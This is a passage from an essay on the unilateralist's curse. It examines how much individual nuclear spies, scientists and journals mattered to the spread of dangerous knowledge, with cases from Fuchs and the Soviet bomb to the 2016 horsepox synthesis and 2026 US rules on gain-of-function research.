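The congressional staff made the first careful estimate of what the Soviet Union had gained. They concluded that Fuchs, May, the machinist David Greenglass and the physicist Bruno Pontecorvo had together advanced the Soviet programme by at least 18 months. They had no access to that programme, so they reasoned from the American one. They argued that it would have been at least 18 months further along if the United States had known early in the war what the Soviets knew by the end of 1945. The estimate includes Pontecorvo because he had fled to the Soviet Union in 1950, although nobody had shown that he was a spy.

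Other estimates have less evidence behind them. William Laurence, the science reporter of the *New York Times*, was convinced that Fuchs had saved the Soviets at least three years and possibly ten, while Fuchs's former colleagues at Los Alamos estimated a year or more. In History Today's *Catching Fuchs*, Rodric Braithwaite, a former British ambassador in Moscow, cites a recent estimate of six months to two years for Fuchs alone, but doesn't say who made it or how. History Revealed's *Klaus Fuchs* calls two years a conservative figure.

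The physicist Georgi Flerov, who helped build the Soviet bomb, gave much the same answer. In 1989 he told an interviewer, whose account appeared in Salon, that the spies had saved one or two years at most. But he had never seen any of their information, and he was annoyed that Soviet intelligence officers were claiming so much of the credit. Other scientists felt the same way. In *The Khariton version*, Khariton and Smirnov (1993) rejected the claim that intelligence officers rather than physicists had produced the bomb. As the bomb's chief designer, Yuli Khariton knew a great deal, but he was also defending his life's work.

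Few Soviet scientists could have known what the spies had contributed. Igor Kurchatov, who ran the programme, received the intelligence reports but could share them with hardly anyone. When he steered colleagues towards the right answer, they attributed it to brilliant intuition. The Carnegie Corporation of New York (1995) quotes Kurchatov telling a senior official that espionage had let his team bypass "many very labor-intensive phases" of the work.

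Most estimates fall between six months and two years, but their agreement is weak evidence, because several of the people who made them were guessing and may have been repeating each other. Wellerstein gives two reasons for thinking that nobody can determine the figure. First, the Soviets redid the work because they couldn't be sure the information was genuine. Lavrentiy Beria, the secret police chief who oversaw the programme, suspected a trap. Second, most of the work of building a bomb is making the fissile material, the plutonium or enriched uranium that explodes. The Soviets had some stolen information about that too, but they had to work out most of the process themselves.

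The dates support Wellerstein's second point. The Soviets had a detailed description of the plutonium bomb by June 1945, but their first reactor for making plutonium started only in June 1948, and they tested a bomb in August 1949. Kurchatov had aimed for 1947. Problems with the reactor forced his team to shut it down for a year. The Soviets had no highly enriched uranium until 1951, so what Fuchs told them about enrichment can't have brought the first bomb forward much. In August 1945 they didn't know where they would find enough uranium ore. By 1951 more than 600,000 people were working on the programme, and about half of them were looking for uranium or mining it.

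Even if fissile material was the bottleneck, information about bomb design may have saved the Soviets some time. Fuchs warned them about a property of plutonium that affects how a bomb has to be designed, which they couldn't yet discover themselves because they had no plutonium. Without his warning, they might have built their reactors, found the problem, and only then begun years of difficult design work. Instead, they could work on the design while they built the reactors. The spies could plausibly have saved them a year or more this way, although we can't tell how quickly Soviet physicists would have solved the problem by themselves.

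In 1945 Khariton and a colleague went to defeated Germany and found about a hundred tons of uranium oxide hidden in a small town. According to Khariton, Kurchatov said that this saved a year in building their first experimental reactor. The find was luck and involved no altruist, but the gain was about as large as many estimates of what all the spies achieved.

### Who would have acted anyway

Each spy probably mattered less than the group as a whole. Hall told the Soviets about implosion first, but Fuchs gave them a fuller description within months, so the Soviet bomb might have arrived at almost the same time even if Hall had kept quiet. The Los Alamos spies didn't know about each other, so each could have thought that he alone was correcting a dangerous imbalance, when he was partly repeating what somebody else had already done. The repetition helped the Soviets somewhat, because two independent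 sources who agreed were less likely to be part of a trap. There may also have been more sources than we know about. Newser's *Newly Uncovered Atomic Spy May Have Been Key for Soviets* summarises reports that a fourth man at Los Alamos, Oscar Seborer, may have passed on more damaging information than the others.

The Soviet decision to build the bomb owed less to the spies than to the Soviet and American governments. In October 1941 a Soviet agent in London sent Moscow a British report showing that a bomb was feasible. Nobody acted on it, partly because the German army was approaching Moscow. The Soviet programme stayed small until the summer of 1945. Then the United States destroyed Hiroshima, and two weeks later Stalin set up a special committee to build a bomb as fast as possible. Holloway thinks Soviet physicists were good enough to have gone ahead without the spies, though more slowly.

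The hydrogen bomb, which is far more powerful, shows that a leak can even slow the recipient down. Fuchs told the Soviets what he had learned at Los Alamos in 1946, but by the end of 1950 the Americans had found that those ideas wouldn't work. In a secret history written in 1952, the physicist Hans Bethe remarked that any Soviet programme based on Fuchs's information "must have led to the same failure" (quoted in Hirsch and Mathews, *The H-Bomb*, 1990). The Soviets gave the information to one team and kept it from another, and Andrei Sakharov, a member of the second team, came up with the design they tested first. The discovery that Fuchs was a spy also helped persuade President Truman to order an all-out American effort, so Fuchs's largest effect on the hydrogen bomb may have been to speed up the American programme.

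It's hard to say whether the time the spies saved did any harm. Without them, the Soviet test would have come between early 1950 and the summer of 1951, if the usual estimates are right. Braithwaite considers that delay insignificant compared with a nuclear confrontation that lasted decades. That seems right about the long run, but the Korean War began in June 1950, only ten months after the actual test. A year's delay would have left the United States as the only nuclear power when the fighting started. This might have made Stalin more cautious about supporting the invasion, or Americans more willing to use the bomb.

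Hall's defenders think what he did was valuable because it helped end the monopoly. ScheerPost's *The Un-Oppenheimer* (2024) presents the journalist David Lindorff's argument that Hall and Fuchs helped create the balance of terror that has prevented nuclear war. That claim is weak, because the balance would have arrived a few years later without them. The Federation of American Scientists points out that the United States showed little inclination to exploit its monopoly, which suggests that the danger Hall feared was smaller than he thought. But the monopoly lasted only four years, so we don't know what a longer one would have led to.

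### Physicists who tried to hold back

Some physicists tried to keep the basic science from spreading before there were any secrets to steal. In early 1939, soon after German chemists discovered that uranium atoms can split, the Hungarian physicist Leo Szilard, then in New York, asked colleagues in several countries to stop publishing on the subject because he feared that Germany would build a bomb. Enrico Fermi, the leading expert in the United States, thought this was excessive but went along with it.

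In Paris, Frédéric Joliot-Curie and his team did not withhold their results. They had found that each splitting atom releases extra neutrons, which could split more atoms and keep a chain reaction going, and they published this finding that March and April. Joliot-Curie replied to Szilard that his proposal was reasonable but came too late, because American reporters had already heard about similar work. The New York physicists then published their results too. Within days of the French team's April paper, two German scientists wrote to their country's war office about the possibility of a new explosive.

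This is close to a pure case of the unilateralist's curse. Everyone involved opposed Hitler, several of them had the same result, and once one team published, the others saw no point in keeping quiet. Joliot-Curie's excuse was fairly good, though. Physicists in at least five countries were working along the same lines, so his silence would probably have delayed others by months rather than years. Those months could still have been useful, because Germany invaded Poland that September and the war soon gave everyone a reason to keep secrets.

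American physicists tried again in 1940, and this time they kept much of their work on uranium out of the journals. Few of them can have expected their silence to give them away, but Flerov noticed that American journals had stopped publishing papers on nuclear physics and correctly concluded that the United States had a secret project. In April 1942 he wrote to Stalin to urge him to start one too. Rudolf Peierls, a physicist who had worked on the Allied bomb, tells this story in The New York Review of Books, but adds that the letter alone might not have been enough, because intelligence reports were reaching Moscow at about the same time. Since a sudden silence can reveal secret work, the physicists might have done better to stop publishing earlier, before outsiders had come to expect regular papers, or to keep publishing harmless ones.

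Peierls had faced the same choice. Early in the war he wondered whether to publish a paper on how to calculate the amount of uranium that a chain reaction needs, and decided to do so. Khariton and a colleague in the Soviet Union used it for their own calculation and stressed how important it had been. Peierls never meant to help anyone build a bomb. Nobody had stolen anything either, and lists of spies leave out ordinary scientific publications like his.

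German physicists may have held back too, but historians disagree about whether they did. The Federation of American Scientists, relying on Thomas Powers's book *Heisenberg's War*, argues that Werner Heisenberg and his colleagues quietly agreed to play down the chances of a bomb and persuaded officials that building one would be too big, slow and uncertain. One of them later recalled that they had gradually built up trust, until each "carried the other's life in his hands". If this account is true, their success was remarkable, because any one of them could have ruined the plan by telling the government what was possible.

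The evidence against it is fairly strong. After the war, British intelligence secretly recorded captured German physicists as they heard about Hiroshima. Heisenberg didn't believe the news at first and was confused about how much material a bomb would need, which would be odd if he had worked it out years earlier and hidden it. Peierls, once his assistant, said that he was bad at arithmetic. Holloway describes a third possibility, that Heisenberg wasn't eager to build a bomb and so never tried very hard to find out what it would take. When Albert Speer, the armaments minister, asked Heisenberg how much money he needed, he named a sum so small that Speer decided the physicists weren't serious. This possibility would explain both the confusion and the small sum, and it would mean that the Germans failed partly because of conscience, though they hadn't planned to fail.

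Whatever their reasons, the Germans' lack of progress did little to slow anyone else, because their enemies couldn't see it or didn't trust the evidence for it. By the summer of 1943 the British were convinced that there would be no German bomb. When a British adviser told General Groves this, he answered, "Well, you may be right, but I don't believe you." Holding back in secret prevents the weapons those people would have built, but it can't reassure a rival who assumes the worst.

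Individual refusals had even less effect. Pyotr Kapitsa, a famous Soviet physicist, got himself removed from the bomb project by criticising Beria, and spent about seven years under something like house arrest. Sakharov at first turned down invitations to work on the atomic bomb. The project went on without them. A single person can be enough to leak a secret, but a refusal can seldom stop a government from building a weapon when it has others to ask.

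### The hydrogen bomb article

The staff of *The Progressive* resembled Hall in some ways, although they gave their information to everyone rather than to one government. In 1979 the magazine prepared to publish an article by Howard Morland, a freelance writer who had worked out the main idea behind the hydrogen bomb from public sources and interviews. He and his editors wanted to show that the idea was no longer much of a secret, and that secrecy mainly kept ordinary citizens out of decisions about nuclear weapons.

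The American government sued to stop them. In March a federal judge, Robert Warren, temporarily banned publication, which American courts had almost never done to a news publication. He accepted that the article was not a do-it-yourself guide, but he thought it might help a medium-sized country get a hydrogen bomb sooner. He decided that even a modest chance of this outweighed a delay in publishing the article. In September a small Wisconsin newspaper printed a letter containing similar information by another amateur researcher, Charles Hansen. The government dropped the case before the appeal court ruled, and *The Progressive* published the article in November.

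Hansen wasn't an independent discoverer, because the lawsuit had drawn him to the subject. His letter is therefore weak evidence that Morland was highly replaceable. By going to court, the government also told the world that the article was worth reading. If officials had ignored the article, foreign scientists would have had to guess whether a magazine writer with little scientific training had got it right.

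Nobody has publicly shown that any country gained from the article, though we wouldn't necessarily hear about it if one had. Five countries already had hydrogen bombs in 1979, and India and North Korea have since said that they tested one. The harm was probably small, because a country can't make a hydrogen bomb without first having an atomic bomb to set it off, and a country that can make atomic bombs has its own physicists. Morland later complained that most people who remember the case think he published instructions for building a hydrogen bomb in a suburban garage, which he calls "a quite impossible task". He seems to hold a similar view of the wartime spies. In a comment posted under his name on Wellerstein's essay, he argued that the role of Los Alamos is highly overrated, because getting the fissile material had always been harder than knowing what to do with it.

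### States and smugglers

Governments have done much more to supply the missing material. In the late 1950s France agreed to build Israel a reactor and a plant for extracting plutonium. The Soviet Union helped China with its nuclear programme until the two countries fell out. China tested a bomb in 1964 and later helped Pakistan. India's first nuclear explosion, in 1974, used plutonium made in a reactor that Canada had supplied for peaceful research. In each case one government provided equipment or training that would have taken the other years to develop.

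Governments have also given away knowledge. In August 1945 the United States published the Smyth Report, an official account of how it had made the bomb, which Peierls writes helped the Soviets choose between the possible methods. Testing a weapon can also reveal information. Hirsch and Mathews argued that the Soviets could have learned the key to the hydrogen bomb by analysing fallout from the first American test in 1952, but documents released since then suggest that they didn't. According to Holloway, they weren't even certain what kind of bomb the Americans had tested. They did react to what they read in the newspapers. As soon as Truman announced in 1950 that the United States would build a hydrogen bomb, Beria took up a proposal for one that he had left on his desk since the previous summer.

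The best-known private supplier was A. Q. Khan, a Pakistani metallurgist who worked for a Dutch company in the 1970s. He took home designs for centrifuges, the machines that enrich uranium, and used them to build up Pakistan's programme. From the late 1980s his network sold centrifuge technology to Iran, North Korea and Libya to help them with enrichment, the bottleneck in making a bomb. Libya also received a bomb design, but it had few engineers and never got close to making a bomb even with this help. It gave up its programme in 2003.

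Khan complicates the comparison between altruists and profiteers. He made money, enjoyed being a national hero and was apparently a patriot, all of which makes it hard to call him an altruist. But he also spoke angrily about Western countries that kept nuclear weapons for themselves and lectured others about them, and Hall said something similar about an American monopoly. Anyone who counts Fuchs as an altruist should hesitate before saying that good intentions played no part in the Khan network.

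Political scientists have tried to measure what makes countries acquire nuclear weapons. Singh and Way (2004), in *The Correlates of Nuclear Proliferation*, found that countries were more likely to pursue them if they faced serious military threats and had enough industry to make the attempt realistic. Kroenig (2009), in *Importing the Bomb*, studied sensitive assistance, his term for another state's help in designing weapons, obtaining weapons-grade material or building plants to produce it. Countries that received such help were more likely to get the bomb, even after he allowed for their wealth and the threats they faced. In a companion study, *Exporting the Bomb*, he found that governments give this help mainly for strategic reasons, such as making trouble for a shared enemy, and less for profit.

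Researchers disagree more about civilian help. Kroenig found that it made little difference, while Fuhrmann (2009), in *Spreading Temptation*, found that countries with more agreements on peaceful nuclear cooperation were more likely to start a weapons programme, especially if they felt threatened. Countries that already want a bomb have more reason to seek reactors and training, so receiving help may reflect a country's ambition as well as contribute to its success. Only ten countries have ever built nuclear weapons, which is too few for statistics to fully separate the two explanations.

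None of these studies measures the effect of individual leakers, and there are too few well-meaning ones to include, so a simple count is more informative. Of the ten countries that have built nuclear weapons, only the Soviet Union clearly got a bomb sooner because of people like Fuchs, Hall and May, and it would have got one anyway. Official assistance probably mattered to at least four others (Israel, China, India and Pakistan), and may have decided whether some of them got a bomb at all. The record supports Hornbein if he means that states and smugglers have done far more than altruists to spread nuclear weapons.

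The nuclear case gives less support to the idea that people who understand a danger won't spread it. Fuchs and Hall worked on the bomb itself, and May knew enough about the project to think that the safety of mankind was at stake. Hall and May said they didn't want the United States to have atomic energy to itself, while Fuchs trusted the Soviet Union. All three also had an unusually capable recipient, with resources that the readers of *The Progressive* lacked. The Soviet Union had first-rate physicists, hundreds of thousands of workers, many of them prisoners, and a dictator who had told Kurchatov to spare no expense, so even a modest amount of information could save it a good deal of time.

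## Pathogen research: a danger on which experts disagree

Biologists agree that a pandemic would be terrible but disagree about whether a particular experiment makes one more likely or helps to prevent it. This is because the same paper can show a health agency what to look out for and an attacker what to try. Nobody can measure either effect in advance, so even careful experts may misjudge a paper badly. In Bostrom and colleagues' model, large errors make it dangerous for people to act alone.

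Four of the best-known disputes concern mousepox, bird flu, a botulinum toxin and horsepox. The horsepox case comes closest to the unilateralist's curse, though a company paid for the work.

### Mousepox and bird flu

The Australian researchers who made the lethal mousepox virus published their work with their government's agreement. According to Lewis and colleagues, the government decided that publication was safer, largely because another group might otherwise make a similar change to a contagious virus without realising what could happen. Critics thought that information about altering smallpox, which kills about 30% of the people it infects, could only endanger society.

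The rival Australian group that called the result predictable also thought nobody should have attempted the experiment. If the result was predictable, the paper was less useful as a warning, but it also revealed less to experts. Less skilled readers could still have learned something from it. The paper did prompt research on drugs that might work against smallpox if a vaccine failed.

In the bird flu case, Ron Fouchier described his result at a conference in Malta in September 2011, before the American advisory board had considered it. Yoshihiro Kawaoka, who had laboratories in Wisconsin and Tokyo, did a different experiment and reached the same general conclusion. The American government had helped pay for this research, but *A Holistic Assessment of the Risks and Benefits* (DiEuliis and Gronvall, 2018) points out that the papers were ready for publication before officials fully knew what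 the experiments had found.

The board looked for a compromise in which only public health experts with a "need to know" would learn which mutations mattered. This proved unworkable because American research that isn't openly published can fall under export controls, which would have kept the information from health agencies in other countries. Flu researchers paused their experiments while governments and the World Health Organization (WHO) discussed what to do. The board changed its advice after seeing revised manuscripts, and both papers came out in 2012. Most of the research later resumed, with new rules for vetting proposals before funding them.

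Governments had a say in both cases, and the experts who advised them were divided, so neither case involved a lone altruist overruling everyone else. Because the two bird flu laboratories had similar results, Fouchier and Kawaoka would both have had to hold back, as the board first recommended.

### A toxin that an existing medicine could treat

In 2013 scientists who had found a new type of botulinum toxin asked a journal to publish their findings without the genetic sequence, which researchers would normally put in a public database. They believed that none of the existing antitoxins worked against the toxin, and the journal agreed to leave the sequence out because nobody yet had a treatment. This looked like a responsible decision, and it went against the usual pressure on scientists to share everything.

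But the secrecy also kept other laboratories from working on a treatment or checking whether the discoverers were right. When some of these laboratories eventually received samples of the bacteria, they found that the toxin resembled known types and that an existing antitoxin neutralised it, so the main reason for secrecy had been mistaken. Their paper appeared in a 2016 issue of the same journal.

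Lewis and colleagues quote a warning, from a commentary on the new results, that it is unethical to impede competitors for "personal, professional, or commercial motives". The warning doesn't show that the discoverers had such motives. But neither withholding data nor publishing it proves altruism, because withholding can protect a scientist's lead over rivals and publishing can advance a career.

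This was the blocking version of the unilateralist's curse, in which one cautious team can keep something useful from everyone else. The damage was probably small, since nobody seems to have gone without treatment because of it and the discoverers could have released the sequence at any time. They couldn't have taken back a published sequence if the toxin had turned out to be untreatable.

### Horsepox and the hundred scientists

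Smallpox killed an estimated 300 million people in the 20th century, and a worldwide vaccination campaign had wiped it out by 1980. The only official stocks of the virus are in two laboratories, one American and one Russian, and a WHO committee oversees all research on them. Horsepox, a related virus, doesn't make people ill and seems to be extinct in nature. In 2016 a team led by David Evans, a virologist at the University of Alberta in Canada, created it from manufactured DNA. This was alarming because it suggested that somebody could recreate smallpox without access to either laboratory's stocks.

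Gregory Lewis, the biotechnology paper's lead author, asked whether this was an example of the unilateralist's curse. *Horsepox synthesis* (Lewis, 2018) imagines 100 well-meaning scientists who each decide independently whether to make horsepox. If each has a 2% chance of wrongly favouring the project, there is an 87% chance that at least one goes ahead. *How do we control dangerous biological research?* (Lentzos, 2018) repeats the example when calling for collective decisions.

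The chance depends heavily on how many scientists could have done the work. If only ten could have, it would be 18%. Evans was an expert on pox viruses, and few laboratories had comparable experience, so the number in 2016 may have been closer to ten than to 100. That would make the curse a weaker explanation for why somebody made horsepox. It would also make Evans harder to replace, so his decision would have mattered more.

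The way he made the decision fits the curse better. Evans had belonged to the WHO committee since 2001, but its members learned of the experiment only after he had finished it, when he added a presentation to their November 2016 meeting. NPR's *Did Pox Virus Research Put Potential Profits Ahead of Public Safety?* (2018) quotes Drew Endy, a synthetic biologist attending his first meeting, who called it "a unilateral act" and found it shocking.

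Evans says the WHO knew. In 2015 he had declared, as a possible conflict of interest, that he was discussing a contract with a company that wanted to synthesise a pox virus. But declaring an interest is not the same as asking for a decision, and *Horsepox and the need for a new norm* (Inglesby, 2018) notes that nobody sought the committee's approval.

Noyce and Evans (2018) write in *Synthetic horsepox viruses and the continuing debate about dual use research* that they obtained a legal review and all the approvals their university required, and that four Canadian federal agencies evaluated the paper at their request. Inglesby doubts that this was enough. University safety officers mainly protect laboratory workers and their neighbours from accidents, whereas the greatest danger here was that the paper might help someone far away to make smallpox. Evans himself had told the WHO that the authorities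 may not have fully appreciated the significance of his work. Someone can therefore follow every rule and still act alone, if nobody has asked the people who approve the work about the main risk.

### One willing journal

Two leading journals rejected the horsepox paper, and at least one mentioned security concerns. A third, *PLOS One*, sent it to its committee that reviews research people might misuse. About half a dozen members discussed it by email for a couple of weeks and consulted no outside security experts. The chair, Grant McFadden, was a pox virus specialist who knew Evans well and also served on the WHO committee. He told NPR that everyone who gave an opinion thought the paper's scientific value outweighed the concerns.

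When word got out, several people wrote to the journal asking it not to publish. One asked why the journal couldn't hold back some details to allow time for a wider discussion. David Relman, a microbiologist at Stanford who tried to stop publication, thought this very reasonable. The paper appeared in January 2018.

The unilateralist's curse can affect journals as well as scientists. Inglesby observes that many journals may reject a paper, but only one has to accept it. If each journal has a 70% chance of refusing a dangerous paper, the chance that three in a row refuse is only 34%. Scientists normally submit a rejected paper elsewhere, which for ordinary research protects against one editor's bad judgment.

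Discussion within the *PLOS One* committee didn't solve the problem either. Its members knew the science, but Arturo Casadevall, editor of another journal, told NPR that editors with such expertise cannot judge how others might misuse the information. Members with similar training may also have shared blind spots.

### Whether the benefits were real

Tonix Pharmaceuticals, the New York company that paid for the work, hoped to sell horsepox as a safer smallpox vaccine. Its head, Seth Lederman, believed that the original vaccine of the 1790s had come from a horse disease and that its modern descendants had acquired dangerous side effects.

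In *A Critical Analysis of the Scientific and Commercial Rationales*, Koblentz (2018) argued that this plan depended on four assumptions: that modern smallpox vaccines descend from horsepox, that horsepox would be safer, that existing vaccines aren't safe enough, and that somebody would buy a new one. If each assumption independently had a 50% chance of being right, the chance that all four were right would be about 6%.

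Koblentz thought the evidence for each was weak. The horsepox strain came from a sick horse in Mongolia in 1976, and its genes suggest it is a cousin of the modern vaccine virus, not its ancestor. Its genes also give no clear reason to expect fewer side effects. Older vaccines caused heart inflammation in some people, but newer ones don't. The United States had already stockpiled 24 million doses of one of the newer vaccines and ordered up to 132 million more. American officials had said they wanted to improve the vaccines they had, not develop new kinds.

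DiEuliis and Gronvall were more optimistic. They pointed out that stockpiled vaccines expire, and that governments may replace them with something better. Horsepox might also protect people against mpox (then called monkeypox) or carry treatments for cancer. Nobody can predict where a line of research will lead. Koblentz accepted that the work might be useful in cancer research, but he was criticizing the argument Tonix had used to justify it.

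Later events gave each side some support. Mpox spread around the world in 2022, so demand for pox vaccines rose far more than Koblentz had expected. But health agencies mainly used the newer vaccine, which he had said made a horsepox vaccine unnecessary.

Evans also had a reason that didn't depend on the vaccine. He told the WHO committee he wanted to show that people could recreate a pox virus in practice as well as in theory. "Someone had to bite the bullet and do this," he told NPR. Inglesby objects that this reasoning could justify almost any dangerous experiment, since a scientist would be creating a new risk to show that it exists.

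The demonstration seems to have had some effect. *The evolution of the United States nucleic acid screening policies* reports that after the horsepox experiment, the American government and companies that make DNA began considering how to strengthen their checks on orders for dangerous sequences. That is a benefit, but people who already believed that recreating a pox virus was possible could have argued for the same checks without the experiment.

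### How much easier it made smallpox

In *Biosecurity Implications for the Synthesis of Horsepox, an Orthopoxvirus*, DiEuliis, Berger and Gronvall (2017) concluded that making such viruses was technically hard and would remain so after the horsepox synthesis was published. They thought the published work might help a skilled virologist, but that most would-be terrorists couldn't use it. They also thought scientists had already assumed the synthesis was possible, and that no policy could take the ability away.

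Noyce and Evans made a similar defence. They wrote that talented scientists could get what they needed from earlier publications, but that the work still required advanced training, inside knowledge and uncommon facilities. Both points can be true if experts could already recreate smallpox and everyone else still can't. In that case the paper didn't help anyone much.

The danger comes from people in between, who have some skill but would have got stuck without the paper. Nobody knows how many there are. McFadden told NPR that specialists would call the advance fairly minor, but Endy, a specialist, said it included things he wouldn't have known how to do. If Endy, who advised the WHO committee, could learn something from the paper, there must be some people in this group, though they may be few.

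Experts also disagree about how bad an outbreak would be. DiEuliis and Gronvall expected doctors to notice smallpox quickly, and the United States has enough vaccine for most of its population. Inglesby was thinking about the rest of the world, where almost nobody is immune and most countries have little or no vaccine. The American stockpile might deter someone who wanted to attack the United States, but it would do less to protect a poor country from an accident.

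Koblentz thought the main risk came from what would follow. In an earlier paper, *The De Novo Synthesis of Horsepox Virus* (2017), he predicted that scientists would start routinely making harmless relatives of smallpox, for good reasons, until many laboratories around the world had the skills to make smallpox itself. None of these steps need seem reckless to the person taking it.

In January 2020 Tonix announced that it had synthesised vaccinia, the virus in existing smallpox vaccines. The horsepox synthesis had drawn criticism from biosecurity experts and the *Washington Post* editorial board, but this time hardly anyone reacted, as Koblentz (2020) complained in *A biotech firm made a smallpox-like virus on purpose*. The muted reaction fits his prediction that people would get used to such work, but there was also less to object to, because vaccinia is already widely available and the method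 was no longer new. Since the same company was responsible both times, the second synthesis isn't evidence that somebody else would soon have made horsepox if Evans had refused.

### Was it altruism?

Lewis's hundred scientists care only about humanity, but the real decision involved a company with investors. American law entitled any company that won approval for a new treatment or vaccine against certain biological threats to a voucher. The company could use the voucher to speed up the government's review of another drug, or sell the voucher, potentially for hundreds of millions of dollars. Tonix mentioned the voucher in a press release, and Lederman told NPR that the company couldn't communicate with investors and partners without publishing the work.

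Evans's own motives are harder to judge. He consulted for Tonix but said he would gain nothing personally from vaccine sales. He also seems to have believed that better ways of building viruses would lead to new vaccines and cancer treatments.

In 2014, Evans traced the only sample of natural horsepox to the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC), and he told NPR that the CDC would have given it to him for research. He didn't pursue this because he feared that a forgotten restriction on the Mongolian sample might later stop Tonix from selling a vaccine. The researchers' paper nonetheless described the sample as "unavailable for investigation". Lederman said that he learned of it only in 2017, and that he wouldn't have wanted to synthesise the virus if he had known about it earlier.

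So the choice seems to have been made for commercial reasons, even though a safer option was available. That doesn't quite settle what Evans cared about, because a vaccine that nobody can sell may never reach patients, and using the natural sample would not have shown that synthesis was possible. But Tonix wasn't acting mainly for the common good, and without its money the experiment would probably not have happened when it did. The horsepox synthesis is therefore better described as a commercial project that a well-meaning scientist may have joined than as a clear case of altruism.

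A weaker form of Lewis's argument still holds, since sincere experts did disagree about the project and one team could settle the matter. Money makes the problem worse. Suppose that a step in the model is worth −2 to the world, and that each person would also gain a private reward that they value as much as 1 unit of public good. The reward raises the chance that one person goes ahead from 2% to 16%. With five people, it raises the chance that at least one goes ahead from 11% to 58%. People who are mostly altruistic can therefore cause much more harm than pure altruists would.

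### Warnings that spread an idea

The critics of the horsepox paper also had to decide how much to say. Esvelt (2018) argues in *Inoculating science against potential pandemics and information hazards* that specialists already knew people could build large viruses, but that few others would have made the connection to smallpox before news articles explained it. Reporters wrote those articles partly because worried experts talked to them. Endy told NPR that the horsepox paper contained new and useful tricks, but he wouldn't name them because he didn't want to draw attention to them.

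A public argument over whether to release something can also draw attackers' attention, and Lewis and colleagues warn that it may reward scientists who want notoriety. ContagionLive's *synthesizing biological threats a small leap from horsepox to smallpox* reports that, in Koblentz's view, horsepox caused less alarm than the bird flu experiments partly because neither Tonix nor Evans had "hyped" it. If he is right, announcing a risky result without hype, though more responsible, may also attract less scrutiny.

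It is unclear how often warnings give people dangerous ideas. The standard examples are still Japan's biological weapons programme and al-Qaeda's, and the evidence for them is uneven. Lewis and colleagues give each a single clause, citing a historical survey for one and a *New Yorker* article for the other.

Historians usually trace Japan's biological weapons programme to Shiro Ishii, an ambitious army doctor who is supposed to have reasoned that nations wouldn't bother to ban a weapon that didn't work. But the programme started in the early 1930s, several years after the Geneva Protocol of 1925, and Japanese officers also suspected the Soviet Union of preparing biological weapons. Ishii was trying to persuade his superiors to fund him, so the treaty may have been a useful argument for something he already wanted to do.

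The evidence about al-Qaeda is better, because it comes from a private document written at the time. In a 1999 memo that journalists found on a computer in Kabul, Ayman al-Zawahiri, later the group's leader, wrote that its members had become aware of biological and chemical weapons only because their enemies kept expressing concern about how easy they were to make. Al-Qaeda had reportedly tried to buy uranium some years earlier, so its interest in weapons of mass destruction didn't begin with American warnings. The warnings may have turned its attention towards biology, though it never carried out a biological attack.

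Both cases are plausible, but two examples in a century are too few to show how often warnings backfire. We also rarely hear about the successes, which are attacks that never happened because someone had prepared for them.

### Has anyone misused the papers?

Nobody has publicly traced an attack, an outbreak or a weapons programme to any of the four sets of papers, though a government that learned something useful from them would keep quiet about it. The lack of known attacks is also limited reassurance because the papers are fairly recent. By the end of 2026 the mousepox, bird flu and horsepox results had been public for a combined 49 years or so. If each had a 10% chance per year of leading to an attack, the chance of seeing none would be less than 1%, so we can be fairly confident that the risk is lower than that. But if the chance were 1% per year, which would still be far too high for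 a disease like smallpox, there would be about a 61% chance of seeing no attacks.

### The rules in 2025 and 2026

When Evans made horsepox, neither the American nor the Canadian rules on research open to misuse applied. Lentzos identified three weaknesses in the American rules. They covered only listed viruses and toxins, and horsepox wasn't on the list. They covered only government-funded research. And they left most decisions to individual researchers instead of requiring a collective judgment.

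The United States has since changed its approach. In May 2025 President Trump ordered tighter controls on biological research. That May and June, the National Institutes of Health (NIH), the main American funder of medical research, issued instructions for carrying out the order, which included ending or suspending some projects. NIH's *USG Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026) announced a permanent policy in July 2026. The policy bars federal funding for "dangerous gain-of-function research", which broadly means work that could make a biological agent more harmful, with serious consequences for society. Clemson University's *New U.S. Government Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026) lists outcomes the policy covers, such as undermining vaccines, making an agent spread more easily and bringing back an extinct one.

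The policy addresses the first of Lentzos's criticisms and part of the third. According to Mondaq's *New Federal Policy Prohibits Certain Gain-of-Function Research And Restricts Certain International Projects* (2026), the policy can apply to any biological agent, not just those on a list. Borderline projects may receive money, but only after review by the researchers' institution, the government and an independent body. Institutions that break the rules can lose federal funding for up to five years.

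Scientists disagree about whether the new policy goes too far. Wain-Hobson, a longtime critic of gain-of-function research, welcomed it in *New USG policy for stopping dangerous GOF research* (2026) and noted that it would prohibit experiments like Fouchier's and Kawaoka's. CIDRAP's *Feds shut down 'dangerous' gain-of-function research, tighten oversight of foreign collaboration* reports that the American Society for Microbiology said the policy would make it harder to respond to future outbreaks. SEJ's *New U.S. Rules On Risky Pathogen Research Draw Mixed Reviews* (2026) reports that even some scientists who wanted stricter rules worried that the wording was too vague. Vague rules could lead cautious universities to block harmless projects, which would repeat the botulinum mistake on a larger scale.

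The policy, which was due to take effect in mid-November 2026, would probably have stopped only one of the four cases. The bird flu experiments had American funding and fit the definition. The mousepox experiment fit it too, but it was Australian. The botulinum researchers had found a natural toxin and hadn't made anything more dangerous. The policy does describe bringing back extinct viruses, as scientists did with horsepox, but they did that work in Canada with a company's money.

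Privately funded research is the largest remaining gap in oversight. Koblentz warned in 2018 that scientists planning the most controversial experiments might seek private money to avoid review, and a ban that applies only to federal funding gives them more reason to do so. The new policy requires institutions with federal funding to monitor some of their privately funded research. CIDRAP reports that a group of government agencies will "explore" further rules for other privately funded research.

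## Rabbits, solar geoengineering and mirror bacteria: harms unrecognised or uncertain

Hornbein's claim that altruists are a minor factor covers only harms that people already understand. When people don't yet understand a harm, individuals might matter more, because no law prohibits what they are doing and their colleagues have no particular reason to object. This section tests that idea against Australia's rabbits, solar geoengineering and mirror bacteria, which nobody has yet made.

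### Ninety shipments of rabbits

Thomas Austin's rabbits provide an unusually direct test of how much one person's act mattered, because many people had already done nearly the same thing. Bostrom and colleagues write that Australia had virtually no wild rabbits before he imported his in 1859, but it already had plenty of other rabbits, the first five of which arrived in Sydney in 1788. *A single introduction of wild rabbits triggered the biological invasion of Australia* (Alves, Carneiro and colleagues, 2022) cites records of more than 90 importations to the mainland before Austin's. In at least 30% of them, people reported releasing the animals into the wild. Nearly all of these rabbits died out or failed to spread.

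Austin's 24 rabbits reached Melbourne on Christmas Day 1859. In 1865 he told a newspaper that he had killed 20,000 on his estate. Rabbits spread at about 100 kilometres a year, the fastest rate recorded for an introduced mammal, and within 50 years they occupied an area 13 times the size of their native range. They now affect 322 threatened species and cost Australian farming more than A$200 million a year, according to *The impact of integrating rabbit haemorrhagic disease virus (K5) release*.

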